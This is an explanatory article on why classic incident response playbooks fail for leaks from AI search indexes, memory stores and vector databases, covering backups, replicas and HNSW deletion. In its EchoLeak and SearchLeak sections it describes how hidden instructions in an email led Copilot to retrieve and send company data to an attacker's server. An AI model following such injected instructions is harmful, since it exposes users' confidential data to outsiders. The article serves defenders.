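# Why classic incident response playbooks fail when an AI system's search index, memory store or model leaks

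## The classic response plan and the AI assets it now has to cover

Incident response is the work of detecting a computer security breach, stopping it, cleaning up after it and getting the organisation running again. An organisation usually has an incident response plan, which sets out roles, authority, phases and reporting duties for incidents in general. The plan is supplemented by playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for particular kinds of incident, such as a ransomware attack. The people who wrote these documents had computers, networks and user accounts in mind. Many organisations now also run AI systems that hold sensitive information in a search index built from company files, a memory store with details about an assistant's users, and the trained model itself. When one of these leaks, responders start from the same plan, but several of its steps do not stop or undo the leak.

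### The plan from 2012 to 2025

The standard template comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61 Revision 2; Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The phases form a loop, and handlers often go back a step, for instance to check whether more machines are infected while still cleaning the first ones.

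The familiar steps of containment, eradication and recovery are all in the third phase. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, which the guide treats mostly as deciding whether to shut a system down, disconnect it from the network or disable some of its functions. Handlers weigh the likely damage against the need to preserve evidence and keep services running. Eradication removes what the incident left behind, by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. In recovery, administrators restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them from scratch, then patch them and change passwords.

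In April 2025, NIST replaced this guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which explains that the old loop suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide, Revision 3, therefore drops the loop and arranges everything under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover policy, knowledge of one's risks and safeguards, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back continuously through a part of Identify called Improvement.

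| Phase in Revision 2 | What responders do | Functions in Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train a team, gather tools, secure systems | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Decide whether an incident has happened and how far it reaches | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Stop the spread, remove the cause, restore service | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
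| Post-incident activity | Review what happened and write it up | Identify (Improvement) |

The new definitions are broad enough to fit a leaking search index. Containment is "preventing the expansion of an incident" and eradication is "mitigating an incident's effects". The examples have changed less and still include quarantining malware, transferring a compromised machine to an isolated network and restoring from clean backups. Nelson and colleagues also stopped giving detailed instructions because, they say, the details now change too often and differ too much between technologies for one static publication. They refer readers to another federal body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for sample playbooks.

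CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) predates the change and follows the four phases of 2012. Its incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity that is, or may prove to be, a major incident, and excludes incidents that responders believe "result from unintentional behavior only". Suppose a company's AI assistant shows a salary file to the wrong employee because somebody set a permission carelessly. That could well count as an incident under Revision 3, whose definition covers any unlawful threat to the confidentiality of information and any violation of security policy, but it would fall outside CISA's playbook. Even in Revision 3, all seven examples that follow the definition involve an attacker.

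### One malware case, start to finish

NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* covers in detail the case where an employee opens an email attachment that installs malicious software on a laptop.

The handlers first find out which hosts, or individual computers they can cut off from the network, are infected, since the laptop may not be the only one. Logs of internet address look-ups can reveal other machines trying to reach the attacker's site, and a network address can be traced to a specific office socket. If they still can't locate a machine, the handlers can unplug a suspect connection and wait for someone to report an outage.

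Then they isolate the laptop. They can disconnect it, shut it down or move it to a separate part of the network where it can still receive updates. CISA's ransomware checklist also starts with determining which systems were hit and isolating them immediately. Isolation can still lead to damage on the laptop, since some malware contacts another machine at intervals and wipes the hard drive when the contact fails. NIST therefore advises starting eradication as soon as possible in many cases. Before that, the handlers copy the disk if they may need it as evidence.

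Antivirus software can remove a shallow infection. NIST recommends rebuilding the laptop if an attacker gained administrator access, if malware replaced system files, if the laptop still misbehaves after cleaning, or if the handlers are unsure how far the infection went. Rebuilding means reinstalling the operating system and applications and restoring the user's data from known good backups. The handlers also fix the weakness that let the malware in, because otherwise the laptop will soon be infected again.

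A backup can itself contain the malware, so the team must choose carefully which one to restore. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) works through a fictional ransomware attack in which the team determines when the infection occurred, identifies the corresponding backups and checks their integrity before restoring anything. The team declares the emergency over once the ransomware is gone, the entry point is closed and every affected machine is back in service.

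### What the sequence takes for granted

The procedure is a sound one for a laptop. It rests on four assumptions, which the guides mostly leave unstated:

1. The harm sits on an identifiable machine.
2. Responders can remove the intruder, whether a person or a program.
3. An earlier, clean state exists.
4. Returning to that state ends the harm.

The malware guide relies heavily on the first assumption and spends several pages on tracking down infected hosts. CISA's guidance is less tied to machines. Its containment list also includes changing administrators' passwords, replacing secret keys and revoking privileged access, which apply to accounts wherever they are used. CISA makes the second assumption explicit by describing the aim of containment as "removing the adversary's access". Bartock and colleagues make the third when they use "last known good state" for the point to which a team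 restores its data after a breach.

NIST's own guidance has never fully held to the fourth. Cichonski and colleagues included a "Not Recoverable" category for incidents, such as when someone takes sensitive data and posts it publicly. They suggested that the response team might then hand part of the work to a more senior group, which would warn the people affected and plan how to prevent future breaches. Bartock and colleagues divide the work the same way in their fictional data breach. The technical team rebuilds servers and restores the data, while others draft notices to customers and arrange credit monitoring, because restoring a database doesn't remove the thief's copy.

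The classic plan covers leaks, but much less thoroughly than malware. Trent (2026) goes further in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, arguing that the discipline still assumes discrete incidents, a bad file to delete and a server to restore. This is one practitioner's opinion, without a survey to show how many organisations work that way. Trent would keep the old phases and change what lies behind them, a milder position than the title suggests. All four assumptions hold less well when the leaking asset is an index, a memory store or a model.

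### Three assets inside one assistant

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that answers questions about internal files. An employee types "How much parental leave do I get?" and receives an answer drawn from the staff handbook. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question, so the model can answer without having been trained on the handbook. Microsoft's *Common retrieval augmented generation (RAG) techniques explained* (2025) gives the usual reason for using RAG, which is that the company can use its own current data without extensive fine-tuning (further training of the model).

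The passages come from a search index built in advance. Microsoft's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* describes a typical arrangement, in which programs called indexers pull documents from the company's storage and send them through a pipeline that splits each document into chunks, short passages of perhaps a few paragraphs. A separate, smaller model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. An index that stores embeddings is called a vector index. Updates run regularly, so a file saved in the morning may be in the index by the afternoon.

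One document therefore becomes many entries. A forty-page salary review might become a hundred, each normally holding the text of a chunk, its embedding and a key. *Azure AI Search*, a technical walk-through on a personal blog, shows how Microsoft's product makes that key by joining a hash (a short computed code), the parent document's key and the chunk's position. The parent's key gives each entry a simple record of where it came from, known as its provenance.

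When the employee asks a question, the software usually makes an embedding of the question too and looks for the entries closest to it. The common measure is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a chunk embedding d,

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results; the bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. A score near 1 means the arrows point in almost the same direction. The software takes the few highest-scoring chunks and, as Microsoft explains in its developer documentation, adds them to the model's input. A responder mainly needs to know that the index holds a copy of the salary review separate from the original file. A derived copy is anything computed from a source record that still carries the record's information, including embeddings, summaries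 and saved answers.

The memory store fills up differently, from conversations with users. Suppose the employee mentions in passing that she is moving to the Leeds office in March and has a grievance open against her manager. During the conversation or at its end, the software picks out what seems worth keeping, often using the model, and writes a short record with her user name and the time. When she comes back the next week, the software looks up the records that seem relevant and puts them into the model's input ahead of her new question. The assistant appears to remember her, although the model has not changed. Nobody uploaded a document about the grievance, and she may not know the record exists.

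The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Employees don't access this file directly. The assistant sends each request to a model endpoint, a network address where a server runs the model and returns its reply. (Security teams also use "endpoint" to mean a laptop or phone.) A single request may contain the company's standing instructions, a few chunks, some memory records and the question. Often an outside provider holds the weights, and the company has only an account and a secret key for the endpoint. Other companies run a model on their own servers, and some fine-tune it on their own records, such as past support tickets. The fine-tuned weights can contain information from those records, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without going through the endpoint.

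### A leak is a different problem from poisoning

These assets can leak or be poisoned. In a leak, information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, as when a junior colleague asks about pay and the assistant quotes the salary review. In poisoning, someone plants false or hostile content, such as a fake expenses policy in a shared folder that the indexers read. Security people call a leak a failure of confidentiality and poisoning a failure of integrity. Cichonski and colleagues already made this distinction, with separate categories for breaches of private or proprietary information and for information that someone had changed or deleted.

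The classic plan handles poisoning fairly well. If the company has a snapshot (a saved copy) of the index from before the fake policy was added, it can restore it and the assistant will give correct answers again. The company must also delete the fake file from the shared folder, or the next update will put the fake policy back in the index.

With the salary review, the same step achieves very little. The text in the index is accurate, and last week's snapshot probably contains it too. Responders have to close the route the colleague used to reach it, find the other copies, and work out who has seen what. Backups address a different kind of problem. Nelson and colleagues describe them as particularly important when an incident affects "data integrity or availability", and don't mention confidentiality there.

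One incident can involve both poisoning and a leak. A planted document may use prompt injection, a hidden instruction that the model wrongly follows, to make the assistant reveal confidential passages. Microsoft advises developers to treat retrieved content as untrusted input because of this risk. Removing the document removes the poisoning and prevents a repeat, but the passages the assistant has already revealed are still a leak. Responders know this problem from ransomware attacks in which criminals copy files before encrypting them, since restoring the files from a good backup leaves the criminals with their copies.

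## Why isolating a machine or restoring a backup does not end these leaks

Isolation and restoration are the best-rehearsed steps in the classic plan, but neither does much against most leaks from an AI system. Isolating a machine usually fails because the information leaves through requests the system is supposed to accept, and because other machines hold the same information. Restoring a backup repairs damaged or deleted data, but when the wrong person reads a salary, the data is still intact. Both steps do help in some cases. In particular, researchers keep finding vector databases that anyone on the internet can query without a password, and cutting those off is the right first move.

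### No intruder and no single machine

The junior colleague who asked about pay and received the salary review was using her own account on an uninfected laptop. The assistant's software searched the index with its ordinary permissions, and the model wrote an answer from the results. A malware handler who examined every machine involved would find nothing wrong.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about an attacker who talks a company's chatbot into revealing another customer's data. On the network, this is one more request that returns code 200, the standard signal for success. The alarms that normally lead a team to isolate a machine look for malware, stolen passwords and intrusions, none of which this attack needs. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise points out that responders know how to isolate a compromised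 system, but this attacker can get the data by asking the right questions, without breaking in.

Often these leaks involve no attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval-augmented generation, describes people who put personal details into documents without realising that software will later index them. It lists exposure to unauthorised colleagues as one of the two main forms of this kind of leak, and attributes part of the problem to storage systems where staff set permissions by hand.

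Taking the colleague's laptop off the network or disabling her account stops her, but anyone else who can use the assistant can ask the same question. Disconnecting a server that holds the index may not help either, because companies commonly run an index as several replicas, identical copies on separate servers that share the work. Engineers add replicas partly so that search keeps working when a server goes offline. If the team disconnects one, the assistant sends its searches to the others, which still contain the salary review. With a hosted assistant, the team can't disconnect the servers at all, because they belong to the supplier.

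Switching off the assistant for everybody, which isolates a service instead of a host, would stop the leak and is sometimes the right choice. Meghnagi and colleagues think it may be the safest option for a customer-facing assistant, even though it hurts the business. They advise companies to work out a graduated set of measures for each system before they need it. In their example, an AI agent (an assistant that can act through other software) loses access to one connector, the link to a particular data source, within minutes and without anyone redeploying the whole application. In the salary case, a comparable measure would block the HR folder and leave the staff handbook searchable. A team can only do this quickly if somebody has already built and tested the control.

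### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known case with no customer machine to isolate. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a business question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with company documents, follow the instructions and send information to a server the outsider controlled. The employee did not have to click on anything.

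Copilot is supposed to retrieve only what the employee may already see, which can include sensitive material, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The leak would therefore have used valid permissions, and an auditor who later reviewed the employee's access rights could have found nothing wrong with them.

Aim's researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft told them so, according to SecurityWeek. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the catalogue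 entry, which carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that the flawed software ran only on Microsoft's servers.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, so we can only infer how a customer would have responded. Responders would have found no infection on the employee's laptop. Isolating it would have left Copilot available on the employee's phone, and to any colleague who had received a similar email. Microsoft's servers did the retrieving. The customer could reasonably have tried to contain the leak by deleting the email, switching Copilot off or narrowing what it could search, but only if somebody had known about the leak. The public announcement came about five months after Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft.

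Restoring a backup would have done almost nothing about EchoLeak, because it repairs lost integrity and availability, and EchoLeak mainly threatened confidentiality. The standard severity score rates these three kinds of harm separately. GCVE lists two scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. In both, the effect on confidentiality is high and the effect on availability is none. The effect on integrity is low in Microsoft's score and none in the database's.

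Microsoft patched this flaw for every customer without their having to do anything, which is a better result than most software flaws get. That also counts against the claim by Meghnagi and colleagues that AI systems lack the "patchable vulnerabilities" traditional frameworks assume. But the broader weakness remained. Willison noted that the same pattern had already turned up in a dozen products that combine private data, text from untrusted sources and some way of sending information out.

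A year later, researchers at the security firm Varonis disclosed another such flaw in Copilot, called SearchLeak. The Next Web reported that this chain of three bugs could have let an attacker take emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and gives users no action to take. Microsoft used the same wording for a separate Copilot flaw in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. In all three cases the supplier handled containment and eradication, but the customer still didn't know from the patch whether any of its information had leaked beforehand.

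### What a backup puts back

Restoring a backup changes what is in the search index, but it doesn't remove the leaked information from the memory, inbox or hard drive of anyone who received it.

The usual checks before a restore don't catch a leaked record either. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to check backups for "indicators of compromise, file corruption, and other integrity issues" before using them. A salary review that should never have been in the index passes these checks because it is genuine, intact and free of malware. A team that followed the advice carefully could approve the snapshot as clean and then restore the leaked record to the index.

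Synchronisation is also a difficulty because, as with the fake expenses policy, the indexers will copy the file back into the index if it is still in a folder they can reach. The classic advice to fix the underlying weakness still applies, but the weakness is now a folder permission or an indexing rule, and the team responsible for it may never have taken part in incident response.

### A payroll file, thirty days later

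In a hypothetical case, an HR officer saves a payroll file in a folder that the indexers read. Thirty days later, an employee asks the assistant about bonuses and sees a colleague's bonus. The file had been split into 40 chunks, each with one entry in the index. The company runs three replicas of the index, takes a snapshot every night and keeps the latest 14. Each snapshot stores one copy of the index, however many replicas are running.

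live entries = 40 chunks × 3 replicas = 120

snapshot entries = 40 chunks × 14 snapshots = 560

The company therefore has to account for 680 entries as well as the file. The table below shows what happens to the leaked entries under several possible responses, all made on the day of discovery.

| What the team does | Entries that can still reach an answer | Entries in snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 120 | 560 |
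| Disconnects one replica | 80 | 560 |
| Disconnects all three | 0, but nobody can search anything | 560 |
| Reconnects them and restores last night's snapshot | 120 | 560 |
| Reconnects them and deletes the payroll entries instead | 0 until the indexers next read the folder | 560 |

Disconnecting one of the search index's three replicas does not stop the leak, because either of the other two can still supply the whole file to anyone who asks a question. Restoring last night's snapshot does not help either, because it also contains the file.

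An older snapshot would be no better. The company keeps 14 nightly snapshots, and the payroll file had already been in the index for about 16 days when the oldest was taken, so all 14 contain it. To have a clean snapshot after an error made D days ago, the company needs to keep at least D + 1 nightly snapshots, which here is 31. With only 14, it would have had to notice the mistake within 13 days.

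Keeping more snapshots may not help much. Suppose the company had kept 31. The oldest would be clean, but the other 30 would hold 1,200 copies of payroll entries between them, more than twice as many as before. Restoring the clean one would also discard a month of legitimate changes, so the assistant might quote last month's travel policy until the indexers caught up. The indexers would then add the payroll file back along with the new policy, unless somebody had already moved the file. If somebody had, the team could clear the index by deleting the 120 live entries, without restoring a snapshot.

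The snapshots are a smaller worry than the live index because nobody can query them through the assistant. If the team moves the file and deletes the live entries today, each new nightly snapshot will be clean and will replace an old one. The 560 entries in the snapshots will fall by 40 a night and be gone in two weeks, provided nobody restores an old snapshot or keeps one as evidence.

These figures are invented, and different ones could give a better result. If the employee had complained the day after the file was added, 13 of the 14 snapshots would predate the error. Restoring the latest of those would remove the file from the index and lose only a day's updates, but the employee would still know the colleague's bonus.

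### Databases left open to the internet

The case for isolation is much stronger when the database is open to the public. Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, comes with its login switched off. If a developer leaves it off and puts the server on a public internet address, strangers can query the database directly, without going through the assistant. Blocking that address closes the route.

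UpGuard (2025) looked for such servers in April 2025 and found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet. Its researchers requested a list of each database's collections (separate sets of documents) and then the contents. About a third of the databases (406) returned some data without a login. The rest rejected the requests or were empty. Most of the 406 looked like experiments with little worth protecting, but 32% had five or more collections, and some appeared to supply working chatbots. One was leaking personal information about Canva Creators, contributors to the design platform Canva.

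Later counts vary. In July, the security company Trend Micro (2025) reported more than 200 Chroma servers with no authentication, along with 2,000 servers running Redis, a general-purpose database that can also store vectors. The company's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini et al.) then reported 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between the beginning of September and mid-December 2025, but doesn't give the share that lacked a login. These figures don't establish a rising trend, because UpGuard tested each server for readable data, while the 2,500 includes every server that appeared over three and a half months of scans.

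Two broader counts from autumn 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports figures from the scanning company Censys showing that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an authentication gate. Neither figure is specific to vector databases, and a visible server doesn't necessarily hold anything confidential.

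LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open database containing over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. Girnus and colleagues used a language model on an isolated computer to sort sampled Chroma documents into categories, and discarded each text immediately afterwards. The ten most common categories included personal information and human-resources data, including payroll. No person checked the sorting, and the researchers recommend taking it with "a large pinch of salt". They also found 39 publicly reachable hosts running software that stores an AI agent's memories, so memory stores can be open too.

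An old playbook would work well for all of these. Orca Security, which found medical records and plaintext passwords in open vector databases, recommends turning on authentication as the most effective step and keeping the databases off the public internet. Any exposed database needs the same protection, and Orca compares the situation with 2017, when researchers and attackers found tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases. The old playbook fits even better where an attacker can take over the machine. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) warned of a flaw that could let outsiders run their own code on exposed Chroma servers. A server breached that way is a compromised host, and the team should isolate and rebuild it like any other.

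Isolating a machine stops further reading but doesn't remove the copies strangers have already made. Orca found an open database that held a company's support tickets, some of which contained customers' passwords. Orca's researchers used these passwords to log in to accounts on other platforms. Taking the database offline would have left those accounts open until the passwords were changed. Owners can make stolen passwords and keys useless by changing them, but they can't do this with most other leaked data, such as a diagnosis or a salary.

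### Poisoning with a known start date

Restoring a backup is also useful, because a database without a login often lets strangers change its data as well as read it. UpGuard showed this on Chroma by uploading misleading documents, removing correct ones and replacing others with text that directed users to sites an attacker might control.

Suppose an attacker did this to the company in the payroll example five days ago, replacing the official form for changing bank details with a fake. The company has 14 nightly snapshots, nine of them from before the change. The team closes the opening the attacker used, restores the newest clean snapshot and lets the indexers add the past five days of genuine updates. The assistant then gives out the right form again. Anyone who used the fake one still needs a warning, but the restore has repaired the index, which it could not do after the payroll leak.

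Choosing a safe backup depends heavily on knowing when the bad data arrived. If the database stood open for six months and nobody logged the changes, the team can't tell which snapshot is the last good one, and rebuilding the index from the original documents may be safer than trusting any of them. In the sample that Girnus and colleagues sorted, a model labeled a few dozen documents as prompt-injection attacks. These suggest that someone may already have been abusing the open databases, though the model could have misread the documents. Teams can also restore earlier versions of memory stores and models, and knowing when the bad data arrived helps there too.

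### Is the framework at fault, or only the playbooks?

Critics of the classic approach differ on what has failed. Meghnagi and colleagues think AI systems break the assumptions behind traditional response frameworks, while the Coalition for Secure AI objects to traditional playbooks. Both still keep most of the old structure. The Coalition organizes its AI response framework around NIST's phases, from preparation to post-incident activity. Meghnagi and colleagues say there is no need to start from scratch and offer a 90-day schedule for extending what a company already has.

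The current NIST guidance gives them good reason to keep it. The guidance doesn't require anyone to unplug a server. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a team could include the type of incident in its criteria for choosing containment measures, and they contrast a compromised cloud service with ransomware on a user's machine. They also suggest considering how long a measure should last, from an emergency workaround of a few hours to a permanent solution. In the payroll leak, the team might switch off search for an hour, block the HR folder for a week and then correct the folder's permissions for good.

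Nelson and colleagues propose that organisations consider authorising cloud providers to contain certain incidents on their behalf. Their example is a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. EchoLeak is a very different kind of incident, but the work is divided between supplier and customer in a similar way.

The argument against the framework is that its flexibility comes from specifying very little. Each organisation has to write its own containment criteria, and the examples of automatic containment still come from malware and compromised machines. The team declares the end of recovery "based on criteria" that the framework does not define. In the payroll case, a team could have search running again within the hour, pass every integrity check and declare recovery complete while 560 entries remained in snapshots and nobody knew who had read the file. The guidance does include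 separate instructions to notify the people affected and to look for signs of the incident on other potential targets, but neither is a condition for closing the incident.

On balance, the playbooks deserve most of the blame. Showing that the framework fails would require finding a step that it mandates and that makes a leak worse. Restoring from backup comes closest, but Nelson and colleagues list it as one of several recovery operations, along with changing passwords and tightening security controls. A team can respond well to the payroll leak while following the framework, but the framework doesn't describe how. That is a weakness because the person on duty will probably be reading the playbook, and a playbook written for infected laptops starts with choosing which machine to isolate.

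New playbooks for AI don't automatically fix this. The Coalition's announcement lists five, covering poisoned training data, prompt injection, false memories planted in an agent, poisoned retrieval data and the abuse of cloud credentials. The prompt-injection playbook seems to fit an attack like EchoLeak. Three of the others deal with bad data, which restoring an earlier version can fix. None of the five clearly covers a case where the assistant shows a payroll file to the wrong employee because somebody saved it in the wrong folder.

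## Stopping and cleaning up a leak from a search index

Responders to an index leak have to stop the assistant from returning the leaked passages and then remove every copy they can reach. In the payroll case, the team should start with a filter because it takes minutes, while a thorough clean-up can take days. The team should also pause the indexers before deleting anything.

| Step | What it stops | What it costs |
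|---|---|---|
| Block or filter the affected results | New answers based on the leaked passages | People entitled to those files can't reach them through the assistant |
| Pause synchronisation | The indexers copying the file back | Answers gradually go out of date |
| Correct permissions at the source | The same leak when updates resume | Staff time, and complaints from people who lose access |
| Delete the entries | Searches returning them once the filter is gone | Very little if each entry records its parent document |
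| Clear cached answers | The assistant repeating answers it wrote earlier | Slower and dearer answers until the cache refills |
| Force physical deletion | Recovery of the entries from the live index's files | Heavy processing and, in some products, downtime |
| Rebuild from a cleaned source | Leftovers that nobody found individually | Hours or days of computing, and space for a second index |
| Test with direct and paraphrased queries | Nothing directly, but it finds failures in the other steps | Staff time |

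### Closing the route

Vector databases generally let software attach conditions to a search, such as excluding every entry from the payroll file. The filter should match the document's key and run before the model receives any passages, because a filter that looks for the word "bonus" in finished answers would miss "Priya got an extra four thousand in December". If the team doesn't yet know which file leaked, it can block the whole HR folder. It could also switch off retrieval and have the model answer without company files, which keeps the assistant running but makes it much less useful.

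A filter protects only the application that applies it. If the intranet's search box queries the same index, someone has to add the filter there too.

Pausing synchronisation keeps the payroll file from returning to the index, but it can also delay the repair. Some systems copy each file's access list into the index along with its text. In those systems, correcting the folder's permissions does not protect the existing entries until the indexers run again, so the team has to update or delete the entries itself. Pausing only the affected folder, if the product allows it, is better because the rest of the index stays current.

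The team then moves the payroll file or narrows access to the folder. It should also check the folder's other files, since whoever misfiled one document may have misfiled others. Updates can resume once the permissions are right.

### Removing the entries and the saved answers

A provenance record lets the team delete all the payroll entries in a single request, by selecting everything with that parent key. If there is no such record, the team has to search for the text and can delete only the entries it finds.

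Even good provenance records miss copies that people made by hand. Someone may have saved the spreadsheet under another name or pasted a few salaries into a presentation, and the index entries for those copies have different parent keys. Before deleting the 40 payroll chunks, responders can use their embeddings as queries to look for such copies. Passages with very similar content should appear near the top of the results, and a person can check which are copies.

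Many assistants also save answers and reuse them for the same or similar questions. They can give a saved answer about a colleague's bonus to the next employee who asks without searching the index, so deleting the index entries doesn't remove that answer. If the cache records which chunks each answer used, the team can remove just the affected answers. Otherwise, the team has to empty the whole cache and pay for the model to generate the answers again.

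### Why a deleted entry can stay in the index

To ordinary users, deletion appears to work well. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 checks across five vector search systems. Each time, they found a query that ranked a record first, deleted the record and repeated the query. The deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results. Once the payroll entries are deleted, then, the index stops leaking them to employees who use the assistant. Someone who obtains the index's files may still find the entries there because of how these indexes are built.

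Comparing a question with every entry in a large index would be slow. Most vector databases therefore offer an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, which links each entry to a limited number of others with similar embeddings. The links form a graph with several layers, from a bottom layer that contains every entry to top layers that contain few and allow long jumps. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to the linked entry closest to the question, and drops down a layer when it can't get any closer. On the bottom layer, it collects a list of the closest entries it finds.

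A search moves through this graph from entry to entry, so a search for the travel policy might pass through a payroll entry. Removing that entry would break the path. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that repair is hard because each entry stores only its outgoing links, so the payroll entry has no record of which entries point to it. To find those, the software would have to scan the whole graph, run extra searches or keep a second set of links.

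So databases commonly mark the entry as deleted, leave it out of results and postpone removing it from the index. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) describes a system that keeps using deleted entries to guide searches until they make up perhaps 1–10% of the index, then repairs the graph in one batch. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) tested Faiss, a widely used vector search library, and found that filtering out deleted entries did not reduce the number of comparisons per search. With 70% of the entries deleted, all 100 audited queries still computed distances to deleted embeddings.

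This mainly hurts search quality, since the user never sees those distances. Marked entries take up places in the limited candidate list, so a search may miss a good result. Forty payroll entries in a large index would make almost no difference.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a deleted record leaves a detectable trace in later results. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after each deletion and measured how far the average moved. In 53 of 54 comparisons, it moved further when they deleted the top result than when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. This would happen even in an index that deleted records perfectly, because removing one of the top five results brings in a replacement, while removing a record from outside the top five usually leaves them unchanged. The movement also persisted after a full rebuild, which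 leaves none of the old links, so it is probably not a trace of the deleted record.

Deleted embeddings that remain on disk are still exposed. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia records into Chroma and deleted 500 through the normal interface. Chroma no longer returned the deleted records, but its files stayed the same size. By reading the index file directly, the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings, practically identical to the originals. The Faiss index they tested has no delete function, so it kept everything. They couldn't read Weaviate's storage format, but inferred that the embeddings remained because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes. This growth is weak evidence that Weaviate keeps deleted embeddings long term, because its *Vector index* documentation describes a clean-up of deleted objects that runs every 300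 seconds by default.

How long an entry stays therefore depends on the product and its settings. *Curator* (2024) explains that a typical HNSW index overwrites an old embedding only when a new one takes its slot. In Qdrant's *Optimizer* documentation, the clean-up starts when the share of deleted entries in a segment (one part of the index) passes a threshold. The sample settings are 20% and a minimum segment size of 1,000 entries. If the 40 payroll entries all sat in one segment of 50,000, the share would be

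40 ÷ 50,000 = 0.08%

and the clean-up would not start until more than 10,000 entries had been deleted. The payroll entries could stay on disk for months unless something else caused a rebuild of that segment.

Ordinary text search also delays removing deleted data. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, the library underneath several popular search engines, marks a document as deleted and reclaims the space only when it merges segments.

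### What physical deletion and rebuilding cost

Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, measured the difference between marking entries and removing them. They implemented three methods in HNSW:

- Logical deletion adds the entry to a list of deleted items, and each search subtracts that list from its results.
- Physical deletion removes the entry from memory along with every link to it.
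- Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the entries that remain.

The index held about 500,000 embeddings, and everything ran on a single processor thread. Marking 100,000 entries took roughly 0.0001 seconds, while physically deleting them took up to 100 seconds. Rebuilding was similarly slow for a batch of that size.

For small deletions, physical deletion is faster than a rebuild. It takes about the same time per entry whatever the batch size, so deleting 40 payroll entries would take around 0.04 seconds at the slowest rate the researchers measured. A rebuild takes nearly as long for 40 deletions as for 100,000, because it has to link up all the remaining entries. A rebuild does give the best search results afterwards, with physical deletion slightly behind. Results after logical deletion got steadily worse as the researchers repeated rounds of deleting and adding entries.

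Physical deletion would therefore be best suited to a small leak, if the product offered it. Researchers have made it faster and better at preserving search quality. Wu and colleagues tested earlier repair methods on one large dataset and found that deleting an entry took two to fourteen times as much work as adding one. They report that their own method deletes an entry with about as much work as adding one. But a responder has to use whatever the installed database provides, usually some form of compaction (rewriting the stored data without the deleted entries).

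The products differ widely in how much service this interrupts. Qdrant keeps a segment readable while it builds the replacement, and any rebuild drops the deleted entries. Lowering the threshold or changing an index setting makes Qdrant rebuild the segments that no longer match. Qdrant warns that this can cause a long period of activity on a large collection. An answer on the OpenSearch user forum, *Removing items from k-NN index*, recommends forcing a merge with an option that expunges deleted documents. Weaviate's regular clean-up slows down and uses more resources as an index grows.

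Chroma's *Vacuum* documentation describes a command that shrinks the database and blocks all reads and writes while it runs. The company recommends shutting the server down first. Chroma keeps its embeddings in a separate file from the records that mark them as deleted, and the command may not rewrite that file, so a team should inspect it afterwards.

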